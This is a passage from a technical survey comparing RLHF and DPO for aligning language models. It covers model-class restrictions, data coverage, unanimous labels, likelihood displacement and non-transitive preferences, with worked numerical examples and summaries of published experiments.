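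When the policy class and the reward-model class are both too small, whether RLHF and DPO reach the same policy depends on how the classes are related. They reach the same policy when the reward models can express the policies' implicit rewards, β·log(π/π_ref), and no others, up to a constant for each prompt. Shi and colleagues call such classes isomorphic. The equivalence follows from the argument that Swamy and colleagues use for the case without a reference policy.

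No realisability assumption is needed, because the implicit rewards already include π_ref. But isomorphism is much stricter than having the same architecture or number of parameters. A reward model made by replacing a language model's final layer is about the same size as the policy, but it generally expresses a different set of functions.

RLHF and DPO can reach the same policy even when a better one is available. With rewards (24, 12, 0) and the same limits on θ as before, both end at θ ≈ 0.76 and score about 15.6. Online DPO reaches the limit θ = 2 and scores about 20.3. Comparisons between the second and third responses favour a negative θ, which is wrong overall because the first response is the best. Online DPO samples these comparisons less often as its policy shifts towards the first response.

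If one method's reward class strictly contains the other's, either method can score higher. In one of the constructions by Shi and colleagues, the only available reward model wrongly prefers one of two equally good responses. That error happens to push probability away from the bad response, so RLHF scores 0.73 and DPO scores 0.67. In another, RLHF has the richer reward class but scores about 0.000005 lower than DPO. These examples prove that neither method is always better, but they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

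In all four cases, DPO's policy is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, and RLHF's policy is the best in the policy class for its learned reward. Which method does better therefore depends on which of these rewards leads to the better policy under the true reward, and that is not necessarily the one that fits the preferences better.

### Experiments with restricted models

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers. An existing harmlessness classifier served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used online DPO and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

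RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being less expressive than the policy. When neither was weak, RLHF's advantage grew as they raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. Both methods have the same optimum in that case, so the growing advantage reflects how the runs approach it. This agrees with the bound for PILAF, which loosens as rewards grow.

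These results support the direction the theory predicts, but the setup favours it. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF received the true reward instead of having to learn it from comparisons. Full fine-tuning also makes the policy class larger than the half-frozen one, but doesn't guarantee that it contains π*. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and point to larger studies with similar patterns. They also use the theory to explain why DPO beat PPO in a comparison in the original DPO paper, where PPO's reward model started from GPT-2 Large and had only three epochs of training.

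### The weight of each pair

A larger class of policies is one way to reduce the disagreement. Another is to choose different pairs to compare, because a DPO policy that can't fit all the preferences has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. Gopalan and colleagues make this precise. They prove that the implicit reward found by DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′)·KL( true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability ),

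where the sum runs over pairs and n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared y with y′. (They call this a reverse KL projection, but in the terms used here it is a forward one, since the true probability comes first.) If some policy fits every pair, all the terms are zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors DPO tolerates.

Their example with three responses, which the first section used to show that the DPO optimum changes with the pairs in the data, can also be used to compare DPO with RLHF. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives (1, 2, 0), so the second response is the best. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy is again proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The policy's implicit rewards are therefore (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant, and no value of θ reproduces (1, 2, 0).

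Let β = 10. If people compare only the first and third responses, whose true reward gap is 1, DPO sets 10θ = 1, so θ = 0.1. The policy becomes (0.367, 0.301, 0.332). It favours the first response, and the best one is now the least likely. Other choices of pairs give other answers:

| Method and pairs compared | θ | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
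| DPO, first and third only | 0.100 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, first and second only | −0.050 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, second and third only | −0.200 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 1.018 | 1.009 |

DPO can move the policy in the wrong direction, as in the second row, or too far in the right direction, as when people compare only the second and third responses. The expected reward is then higher than RLHF's, but the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

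With an accurate reward model, RLHF can't reduce expected reward below that of the reference policy, even if the model can represent only a limited class of policies. The reference policy belongs to this class and has no KL penalty, so its RLHF objective equals its expected reward. The best policy in the class has an objective at least that high, and its expected reward is that objective plus a non-negative penalty, so its expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. DPO doesn't guarantee this when the class is too small to include the RLHF optimum.

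The RLHF row assumes that the reward model has learned all three rewards correctly. If people never evaluated the second response, its learned reward would be arbitrary and RLHF could fail too. The comparison becomes fair if people compare every pair of responses, but compare the first with the third far more often than the other pairs. With unlimited data, a flexible reward model then learns (1, 2, 0) even if the other pairs make up only a small share of the comparisons, while DPO's θ stays close to 0.1. If the reward model were also limited to rewards of the form (c, −c, 0), the reward and policy classes would be isomorphic and RLHF would reach the same wrong solution as DPO.

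With more than two responses, DPO matches probabilities within the chosen pairs, which is generally a different problem from matching π* as a whole. Ji and colleagues argue that DPO corresponds to minimising KL(π* ‖ π), and that its policy therefore spreads over the peaks of π* without concentrating on the best ones. But in the example, the policy that minimises KL(π* ‖ π) has θ ≈ −0.052, almost the same as RLHF's −0.053, while DPO's values run from −0.2 to 0.1. The direction of the KL divergence therefore doesn't explain DPO's failure here.

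RLHF can also be written as a fit to pairs. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the RLHF objective is, up to a constant factor, that of a squared-error loss between the true and implicit reward gaps on pairs sampled from the current policy. RLHF therefore differs from DPO in two ways: it measures errors in rewards rather than in choice probabilities, and it weights pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce them rather than by their frequency in the dataset.

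Both differences become small when reward gaps are near zero, β is large, and the compared pairs are independent samples from π_ref. When reward gaps are near zero, the KL divergence between two choice probabilities is close to one eighth of the squared difference in gaps. A large β keeps the current policy near π_ref. DPO and RLHF then nearly agree, even though the policy class is too small to contain the RLHF optimum. The row with all pairs equally common comes close to the sampling condition, since the reference policy is uniform. DPO still gives a θ of −0.043 where RLHF gives −0.053, mainly because a reward gap of 2 isn't small.

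The uniform reference policy in the example has broad coverage. It gives every response a probability of 1/3, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO can move in the wrong direction despite this coverage, which earlier work had treated as the important condition for DPO.

### Changing the loss to recover RLHF's solution

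If the policy class can't be enlarged, one can look for a loss that has the same best policy within the class as RLHF. Efficient exact optimisation (EXO), introduced by Ji and colleagues, does this by restoring the reverse KL. It draws K responses to a prompt from the starting model and forms two distributions over them. In the simplest version, one is proportional to π/π_ref and the other to exp(r/β). EXO minimises the reverse KL divergence between them. As K grows, its updates follow the same direction as those of reinforcement learning for any policy class. This version still needs a reward model to score the responses, so it keeps RLHF's first stage and replaces only the reinforcement learning algorithm.

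Gopalan and colleagues keep the single-stage DPO loss and add variables to it. Their method, AuxDPO, starts from an approximation of the RLHF objective near the reference policy. With a first-order approximation to the expected reward and a second-order approximation to the penalty, the best parameters are

θ* ≈ θ₀ + (1/β)·F⁺·g.

Here θ₀ are the parameters of the reference policy, and g is the gradient of expected reward at θ₀. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's distribution changes as each parameter changes, and F⁺ is its pseudoinverse. In the three-response example, F = 2/3 and g = −1/3, so θ* ≈ −1/(2β). At β = 10, this gives −0.05, close to the exact value of −0.053.

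In this approximation, the reward affects the RLHF solution only through g, so changing the reward without changing g leaves the solution the same. AuxDPO gives every response an extra number δ, adds it to the implicit reward in the DPO loss, and requires that the δ values together contribute nothing to g. During training, δ can then account for the parts of people's preferences that the policy class can't express.

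In the example, the first two responses must have the same δ. If we set the third response's δ to zero, we can write the augmented rewards as (βθ + c, −βθ + c, 0). These match the true rewards (1, 2, 0) when c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5, which gives the desired θ = −0.05. Since the augmented rewards fit every pair exactly, the comparison counts no longer matter, provided that the comparisons link all three responses. If people compared only the first and third, the data would fix βθ + c = 1 but leave θ undetermined.

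Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each of the other pairs. DPO reached θ = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895, while AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.199. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached θ = −0.43 and an expected reward of 1.17, and AuxDPO's result did not change.

The DPO values come from the loss at β = 1, where the approximation behind AuxDPO is no longer accurate. The exact RLHF optimum within the class has θ ≈ −1.0 and an expected reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance to this optimum. Its theorem guarantees the RLHF solution, up to a small error, only for sufficiently large β.

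They also trained three language models and measured how often each gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. "In-domain" means they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain results, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting model.

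| Model | Benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
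| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. When the 8-billion-parameter model generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro, its accuracy was 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also used more memory. On most of the GPUs used for that model, it reserved about 81 GiB, compared with about 26 GiB for DPO.

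These are useful improvements over DPO, but they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF optimum, because none of the comparisons includes a model trained with RLHF, and accuracy on chosen and rejected responses isn't the RLHF objective. In a separate experiment that bears more directly on the theory, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They report that AuxDPO's advantage was clear when they trained only the last block or a small adapter within it, as one would expect if limited capacity is what hurts DPO.

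### From toy classes to language models

DPO's failure in the three-response example doesn't depend on a large β. If people compare only the first and third responses, DPO's solution is exactly θ = 1/β. At β = 0.1, it gives the first response 99.995% of the probability, while RLHF with the true reward gives almost all of it to the second. The approximation matters for the formula for θ* and for AuxDPO, which depends on it.

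Whether β is large enough depends on the scale of the rewards. Yang and colleagues, for example, used β = 0.1 when they measured how often the RLHF optimum fails to favour the preferred response. At that value, if people split 73 to 27 on a pair, the optimum changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. An approximation that assumes small changes from the reference policy is unreliable in that case, though it may be adequate where preferences are weak or training stops early.

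AuxDPO's constraint also changes at this scale. The theory covers every possible response to every prompt. These far outnumber the parameters, so many values of δ don't affect g. The implementation uses only the responses in the dataset, or in one batch, which are far fewer than the parameters. If the gradients of their log-probabilities are linearly independent, as seems likely, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues use a soft penalty and add a term that keeps δ away from zero. This may be a good training method, but their proof doesn't cover it, and its benchmark gains could have another cause.

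The toy policy classes use a single parameter that always lowers the probability of one response when it raises that of another, which is an extreme version of what happens in a neural network. These examples show that shared parameters can make DPO and RLHF disagree, but they don't show how strongly shared parameters link the responses to a real prompt. Neither set of language-model experiments measures the distance between DPO's policy and the best policy in the class.

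Training pairs may also conflict less in a large model, because a model with far more parameters than there are comparisons may be able to fit every pair at once. The number of times each pair occurs would then hardly affect the fit. The probabilities of responses that nobody compared would still depend on how the model generalises from the fitted pairs.

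## What do limited preference data change?

Now suppose that the policy can represent any distribution, which removes the problems of the previous section, but the preference data are limited. People may never have compared some responses. Each pair may have only one label, or several that all agree. Or there may be too few comparisons to estimate the rewards accurately. DPO and RLHF often behave differently in these cases, usually because of some restriction on the reward model or the policy, not simply because RLHF uses a reward model.

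### Responses that nobody compared

In the running example, the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards are (0, 1, 2) and β = 1. If people compare only A and B, however many times, DPO fixes π(B)/π(A) at about 1.631 but doesn't constrain the probability of C, so a policy that never answers C can have the same loss as one that answers C 99% of the time.

The reward for C is equally unconstrained. If the reward model gave C a reward of 10, the RLHF-trained model would answer C 99.97% of the time. In practice, developers usually keep rewards within a fixed range by clipping or normalising them. If the rewards must lie between 0 and 2, C's probability must be between 0.05 and 0.53. If A's reward is also fixed at 0, the lower limit rises to 0.13.

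| Method, with only A and B compared | Probability of C | Lowest possible RLHF score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.27 |
| RLHF, rewards between 0 and 2 | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RLHF, same range, A's reward fixed at 0 | 0.13 to 0.53 | 0.68 |

The scores use the true rewards, and the reference policy scores 0.70. So even RLHF with bounded rewards can do worse than no training.

The bound on rewards works only with the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the trained policy would always give the highest-reward response, so C's probability would normally be either 0 or 1. RLHF averages the penalty over the policy's own responses, so C affects the penalty whenever the policy produces it. DPO's loss also contains π_ref, but only at the responses that people compared.

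C's final probability under DPO depends on the optimiser and the network. If every response has its own logit, gradient descent on A and B moves their logits by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training ends with C's probability at about 0.20. That is a reasonable outcome, but the loss doesn't determine it, and in a network with shared parameters C's probability could rise or fall a lot. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give almost the same example for IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared-error loss, and find infinitely many minimisers.

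### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem. They assume that the compared responses come from π_ref and distinguish two coverage conditions:

- Global coverage: no policy whatsoever makes any response more than K times as likely as π_ref does.
- Local coverage: the same holds with a constant K_loc, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

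Global coverage must hold even for the policy that always gives the rarest response, so K is at least one divided by that response's probability. K is 5 in the running example, but it is extremely large for a language model that writes whole paragraphs.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned rewards over responses from π_ref. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best RLHF score by at most about K·√ε, and RLHF by at most about K_loc·√ε. The RLHF bound is never larger than the DPO bound and can be much smaller.

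RLHF needs only local coverage because it limits how far its policy can go from π_ref in KL divergence, which DPO does not. Suppose the learned rewards lie between −R and R. The RLHF policy scores at least as well as π_ref on the KL-penalised objective, and π_ref has no penalty, so the policy's penalty β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) can't exceed its gain in learned reward. That gain is at most 2R, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

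Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose β = 1 and DPO's implicit rewards, measured against the true normalising constant, are 0.1 too low for both of the other responses. Each then has e^(−0.1) times its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to the third response. Since π_ref never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score is minus infinity, even though the average reward error on the data is small.

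The infinity arises from a zero probability, which language models don't normally assign. But in a real model too, small errors on well-covered responses can move probability to poorly covered ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third response an infinite reward, which is why their theorem assumes bounded rewards. They also note that the usual equivalence argument requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, while supervised learning can at best make it right on average over the data.

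Discarding every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R/β could repair DPO, but this isn't feasible for a language model. Song and colleagues instead propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh samples from the current policy. These samples need no labels or reward model. If only A and B have been compared in the running example, HyPO with a very small λ gives C a probability of about 0.22, as RLHF would if C's reward were the policy's average reward over A and B.

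HyPO did better than DPO in Song and colleagues' 2024 experiments. On a task of summarising forum posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence from π_ref, at 49 against 69 for DPO. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. Song and colleagues note that PPO's published win rates on this task are still higher.

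However, HyPO doesn't in general have the same optimum as RLHF, because its penalty has a fixed weight λ and pulls the solution towards π_ref even when the data are unlimited and cover everything. A hard limit of 2R/β would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged, because that optimum already satisfies the limit.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

A small KL divergence still allows large changes in the probability of individual responses. If a policy assigns 10% probability to a response that is e^20 (about 485 million) times less likely under π_ref, its KL divergence from π_ref can be only about 1.9. A dataset sampled from π_ref would almost certainly not contain that response, so its learned reward would be extrapolated from other responses and could be wrong.

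Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is a fault of the KL penalty and therefore affects both RLHF and DPO. They add a chi-squared penalty, which is, up to a constant, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. For the 10% response above, the chi-squared average would be about 48 million. The chi-squared divergence also measures how well a reward model trained on responses from π_ref carries over to responses from π.

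The DPO derivation works for the new objective with one change. At its optimum,

r(x, y) = β·φ(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z.

The constant cancels in reward differences as before, so we only need to replace log z with z + log z in the DPO loss. Huang and colleagues also clip the differences, and call the result χPO. The log z term comes from keeping some KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimum could give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward would no longer hold.

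If the rewards have range R, the optimum under the mixed penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under KL alone, the factor can be as large as exp(R/β). For R = 2 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 21 and 485 million.

χPO therefore has a different target from RLHF. With all pairs compared and unlimited data, its solution in the running example at β = 1 is about (0.326, 0.335, 0.339), while the RLHF optimum is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). It gives up some reward for protection against errors. If people compare only A and B and the rewards lie between 0 and 2, the mixed penalty keeps the probability of C between 0.10 and 0.34. The policy's score on the RLHF objective is then between 0.58 and 0.94, against 0.49 and 1.03 with the KL penalty. Part of this caution comes simply from adding a second penalty at the same β.

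In return, Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. Choose any policy to compete with, and let c be its average ratio π/π_ref over its own responses. With a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that policy's by at most about

V·e^(2R)·√( c·log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and V is a limit on the differences in implicit reward. The data need to cover only the competitor, not every policy that training might reach. In the running example, c is about 1.75 for the RLHF optimum and 5 for the policy that always answers C.

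The theorem assumes that the compared responses come from π_ref, so it doesn't cover a dataset that omits C. The factor e^(2R) is also large, about 55 at R = 2 and 485 million at R = 10, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Developers can't use the result to decide how many comparisons to collect, but it does show that some of the damage from poor coverage comes from the choice of penalty. Song and colleagues conjecture, for the same reason, that RLHF can't achieve a guarantee of this kind with the KL penalty.

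### Labels that never disagree

Even when the data cover enough responses, a problem arises if every label for a pair favours the same response. If 80% of raters would prefer one response, three independent raters will all choose it 51% of the time. Pairs with only one label always have this problem.

When one response wins every comparison (p = 1), the derivative of the DPO loss, σ(u) − p, is negative for every finite implicit reward difference u, so increasing u always lowers the loss. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref at any given loss, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite u. For example, the loss on the pair reaches 0.01 at u ≈ 4.6, which means changing the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 4.6 if β = 1 and by 46 if β = 0.1.

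A reward model without regularisation has the same problem. If the reward gap is infinite, the RLHF optimum gives the losing response zero probability whatever β is. The proof by Azar and colleagues that DPO and RLHF agree even without Bradley–Terry preferences does not cover this case, because it assumes that the best-fitting rewards exist.

They explain that RLHF nevertheless tends to cope better in practice because developers regularise the reward model or stop its training early. The reward model then underfits and its reward gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still counteract them. In the running example, if B always beats A and rewards must lie between 0 and 2, the reward model sets the gap at 2 and RLHF still answers A between 12% and 17% of the time, whereas DPO drives A's probability towards zero.

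Azar and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation with three responses, one label for each pair and a consistent ranking. They trained a policy with a separate parameter for each response for 18,000 steps, using ten random seeds. DPO gave nearly all the probability to the top response at every regularisation strength they tried. Developers can also stop DPO early, but then the stopping point determines how far the policy moves, instead of β.

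One-sided labels are worse when coverage is also poor. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any positive probability. Suppose the possible responses are A, B and C, and the only label is that B beat A. Policies that give them probabilities (0, 0.999, 0.001) and (0, 0.001, 0.999) both minimise the loss, even though the second puts nearly all its probability on C, which nobody evaluated. Fisch and colleagues argue that real training resembles this case, because datasets often have one label per pair and models have far more parameters than there are comparisons.

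### Distilling a reward model

Their remedy is to fit a reward model first and then train the policy to reproduce its reward differences. For each pair of responses, reward distillation minimises

( r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − [implicit reward of y₁ − implicit reward of y₂] )²,

where r̂ is the fitted reward. Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser over all policies is the RLHF optimum for r̂, for any β > 0. The rewards must be finite, π_ref must give every response positive probability, and the pairs must include every combination of responses. The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. The result fits with the finding in the previous section that RLHF's gradient is that of the same squared error on pairs sampled from the current policy. Distillation uses a fixed set of pairs instead, which makes no difference to the optimum if some policy fits all of them exactly.

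Distillation can also reduce the coverage problem, because its pairs need no human labels. If people have compared only A and B, a developer can add pairs containing C and score them with the reward model. The added pairs determine C's probability, though the score for C is still an extrapolation. Distilling on the original pairs alone would leave C's probability as unconstrained as it is under DPO.

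Distillation helps the policy avoid degenerate solutions because the reward model is regularised, which limits the reward gaps that the policy learns to match. Fisch and colleagues say that any real-valued reward model avoids these solutions, which is strictly true because its gaps are finite whenever training stops. But a DPO policy's margins are finite then too, and without regularisation, a reward model trained for long enough on one-sided labels would have enormous gaps, which the policy would then copy.

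They also propose pessimistic versions, which guard against a bad reward model by optimising for the worst case in a set of plausible reward models. These versions add γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the distillation loss or the DPO loss. This KL swaps the arguments of the one in RLHF, and it becomes infinite if π gives zero probability to any response that π_ref can produce. With two responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a label that always favours the first, the DPO version gives the first response a probability of (1 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.955 for γ = 0.1 and 0.75 for γ = 1. Plain DPO drives it to 1. With accurate population preferences, the extra term would move the solution away from the RLHF optimum, as HyPO's penalty does.

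Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on preference data with a misleading bias in summary length. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and scored the trained policies with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Distillation, especially in its pessimistic forms, beat DPO and IPO on biased data and did about as well on unbiased data.

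### Why preferred responses can lose probability

Developers often see preferred responses become less likely during DPO training, which is called likelihood displacement. The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Both can become less likely as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more probability, and other responses then become more likely.

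Displacement is sometimes correct. At the RLHF optimum of the running example, B has a probability of 0.292, slightly below its initial 0.3, although people prefer it to A. Probability has moved from both A and B to the best response, C. Song and colleagues make a similar point about datasets that contain only mediocre responses. If the policy's features let it generalise correctly, it should lower the probability of both responses in each pair and raise that of a better response that isn't in the data.

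Fisch and colleagues use a toy model to show how DPO can generalise badly. In this model, a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. They prove that, when preferred and rejected responses differ in few words, DPO moves probability towards sequences that repeat the preferred response's most distinctive word.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, "very", "good", "poor" and "answer", all equally likely at first, and people prefer "very good answer" to "very poor answer". DPO raises the parameter for "good" by some amount t and lowers the one for "poor" by t. The other two words occur in both responses, so their parameters don't change.

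| t | "very good answer" | "very poor answer" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.56% |
| 1 | 2.07% | 0.28% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 74.7% |

As t grows, the preferred response's probability rises slightly and then falls almost to zero. If the labels are unanimous, t grows without limit. If people prefer the first response 73.1% of the time and β = 1, training stops at t = 0.5, before the large drop. With the same preference rate and β = 0.1, training stops at t = 5, where the preferred response has a probability of about 0.004%. Unanimous labels therefore make displacement worse, but it can also happen without them.

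RLHF can fail in the same way. A reward model that also scored answers by counting words, with equal and opposite weights for "good" and "poor", would give its highest score to "good good good". The RLHF optimum for that reward is exactly the DPO policy. RLHF does better only if its reward model gives the repeated word a low score, or if the developer limits the reward.

In language models, the consequences can be more serious than repetition. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that probability can move from preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning. In its experiments, this displacement could make a language model less safe when it was trained on preference data to refuse unsafe prompts. The main cause was pairs with similar responses, which agrees with the word-counting model. The paper introduces the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures this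 similarity from the model's internal representations of the responses. Removing pairs with high length-normalised CHES scores prevented the loss of safety.

### Too few comparisons

Even with good coverage and labels that reflect people's true preferences, a finite dataset gives only estimates. DPO and RLHF may then need different numbers of comparisons to get equally close to the optimum they share. They need the same number in the simplest setting, where a response is a single choice and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. The reward model and the policy then have the same unknown weights, which are equally hard to estimate with either method.

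The task by Shi and colleagues from the opening section is different. Its responses consist of two tokens with d features each. The second token adds a simple reward, and the first token's reward depends on only k features, far fewer than d. The reward is therefore sparse (most of its weights are zero), and a reward model has to find only those k weights. A policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so its preference for a first token must also include the value of what is likely to follow. In this construction, that value depends on all d features, so the optimal policy is not sparse.

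Let n be the number of comparisons, and measure error as the average squared error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. Ignoring constants, Shi and colleagues prove that

- DPO's error is at least d/n in the worst case;
- the reward model's error is at most √(k·log d/n), if its training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions.

The opening section gave the second rate without the square root. Sparse estimators can reach that faster rate under stronger conditions on the data, but the theorem proves only the slower one, so the hundredfold advantage stated there doesn't follow from it. With the proven bounds, the advantage for d = 10,000 and k = 10 depends on n:

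| Comparisons n | DPO error, at least | Reward-model error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.068 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

The second bound is smaller when n is below d²/(k·log d), or about 1.1 million here. Above that, the bounds no longer show which method is better. They don't show that DPO overtakes the reward model, since a fit without the sparsity penalty already has an error of at most about d/n.

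The guarantee for the final policy is weaker. The upper bound on RLHF's shortfall in score contains the fourth root of k·log d/n, while DPO's shortfall is still at least of order d/n. If we ignore factors that depend on the geometry of the data, RLHF has a proven advantage only up to about 48,000 comparisons in the same example.

The result also depends on what information the DPO estimator is allowed to use. The dense part of the policy's weights comes from π_ref and the second token's reward, whose weights the construction treats as known. An estimator could therefore compute the dense part and subtract it, which would leave the same sparse estimation problem as for the reward model. Ordinary DPO training doesn't do this, so the theorem describes a real disadvantage of DPO, but the comparisons contain enough information for a better method to avoid it.

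To see whether the difference appears in a real model, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, using its judgements of either which answer is better or which is safer. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. With fewer comparisons, the explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't establish that human preferences are sparse in the model's features, so the advantage could also come from some other difference in how the two models generalise.

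## What if no single reward function explains the preferences?

The previous sections mostly assumed that people's choices come from some reward function, even where the models were too small or the data too limited to recover it. Real choices may not come from any reward function. In an earlier example, people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. DPO and RLHF both returned the reference policy, so they reached the same solution, but it did not reflect those preferences.

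### Log-odds that don't add up

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of people's choices are reward differences, which cancel for any three responses:

[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] + [r(y₂) − r(y₃)] + [r(y₃) − r(y₁)] = 0.

If people's choices follow the model, their log-odds must therefore sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Each step in the cycle has log-odds of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so the three steps sum to about 2.54. No rewards can produce that sum, even with a larger network or more data.

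Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, a single reward function explains the preferences. One such function sets the reward of y to the log-odds of preferring y to y₀, where y₀ is any fixed response. Because the log-odds sum to zero around the triangle of y, y′ and y₀, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ equal the reward of y minus the reward of y′.

Preferences can fail this test without being cyclic. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but under Bradley–Terry the first two figures imply that people prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. These rewards give the correct ranking but predict 64%, 64% and 76% instead of 70% for each pair.

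### How much the misfit costs

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the misfit with a quantity called triangle-curl, written I. It is the average square of the sum of three log-odds, namely that a first response is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The three responses are drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the compared responses. I is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds for the responses that can occur in the data.

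They use it to bound DPO's excess loss, which is the gap between DPO's loss and that of a predictor that knows the true choice probability for every pair:

- The best achievable excess loss is at most E/8 + I/24. Here E is the mean squared error that arises because the model can't represent the best reward differences. It shrinks as the model grows, but I doesn't.
- The excess loss is at least δ²·I/6, provided that all the true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ.

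Setting each response's reward to its average log-odds against a random opponent minimises the mean squared error in the log-odds, leaving an error of I/3. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error in the log-odds raises the expected loss by at most one eighth of its square. The average increase is therefore at most I/24.

In the 70% cycle with three equally common responses, 2/9 of the random triples contain all three, so I ≈ 2/9 × 2.54² ≈ 1.44. The upper bound for an unrestricted model is then 0.060, and the lower bound, with δ just below 0.3, is 0.022. The actual excess loss is 0.055. (This average includes draws in which a response meets itself, which cost nothing.)

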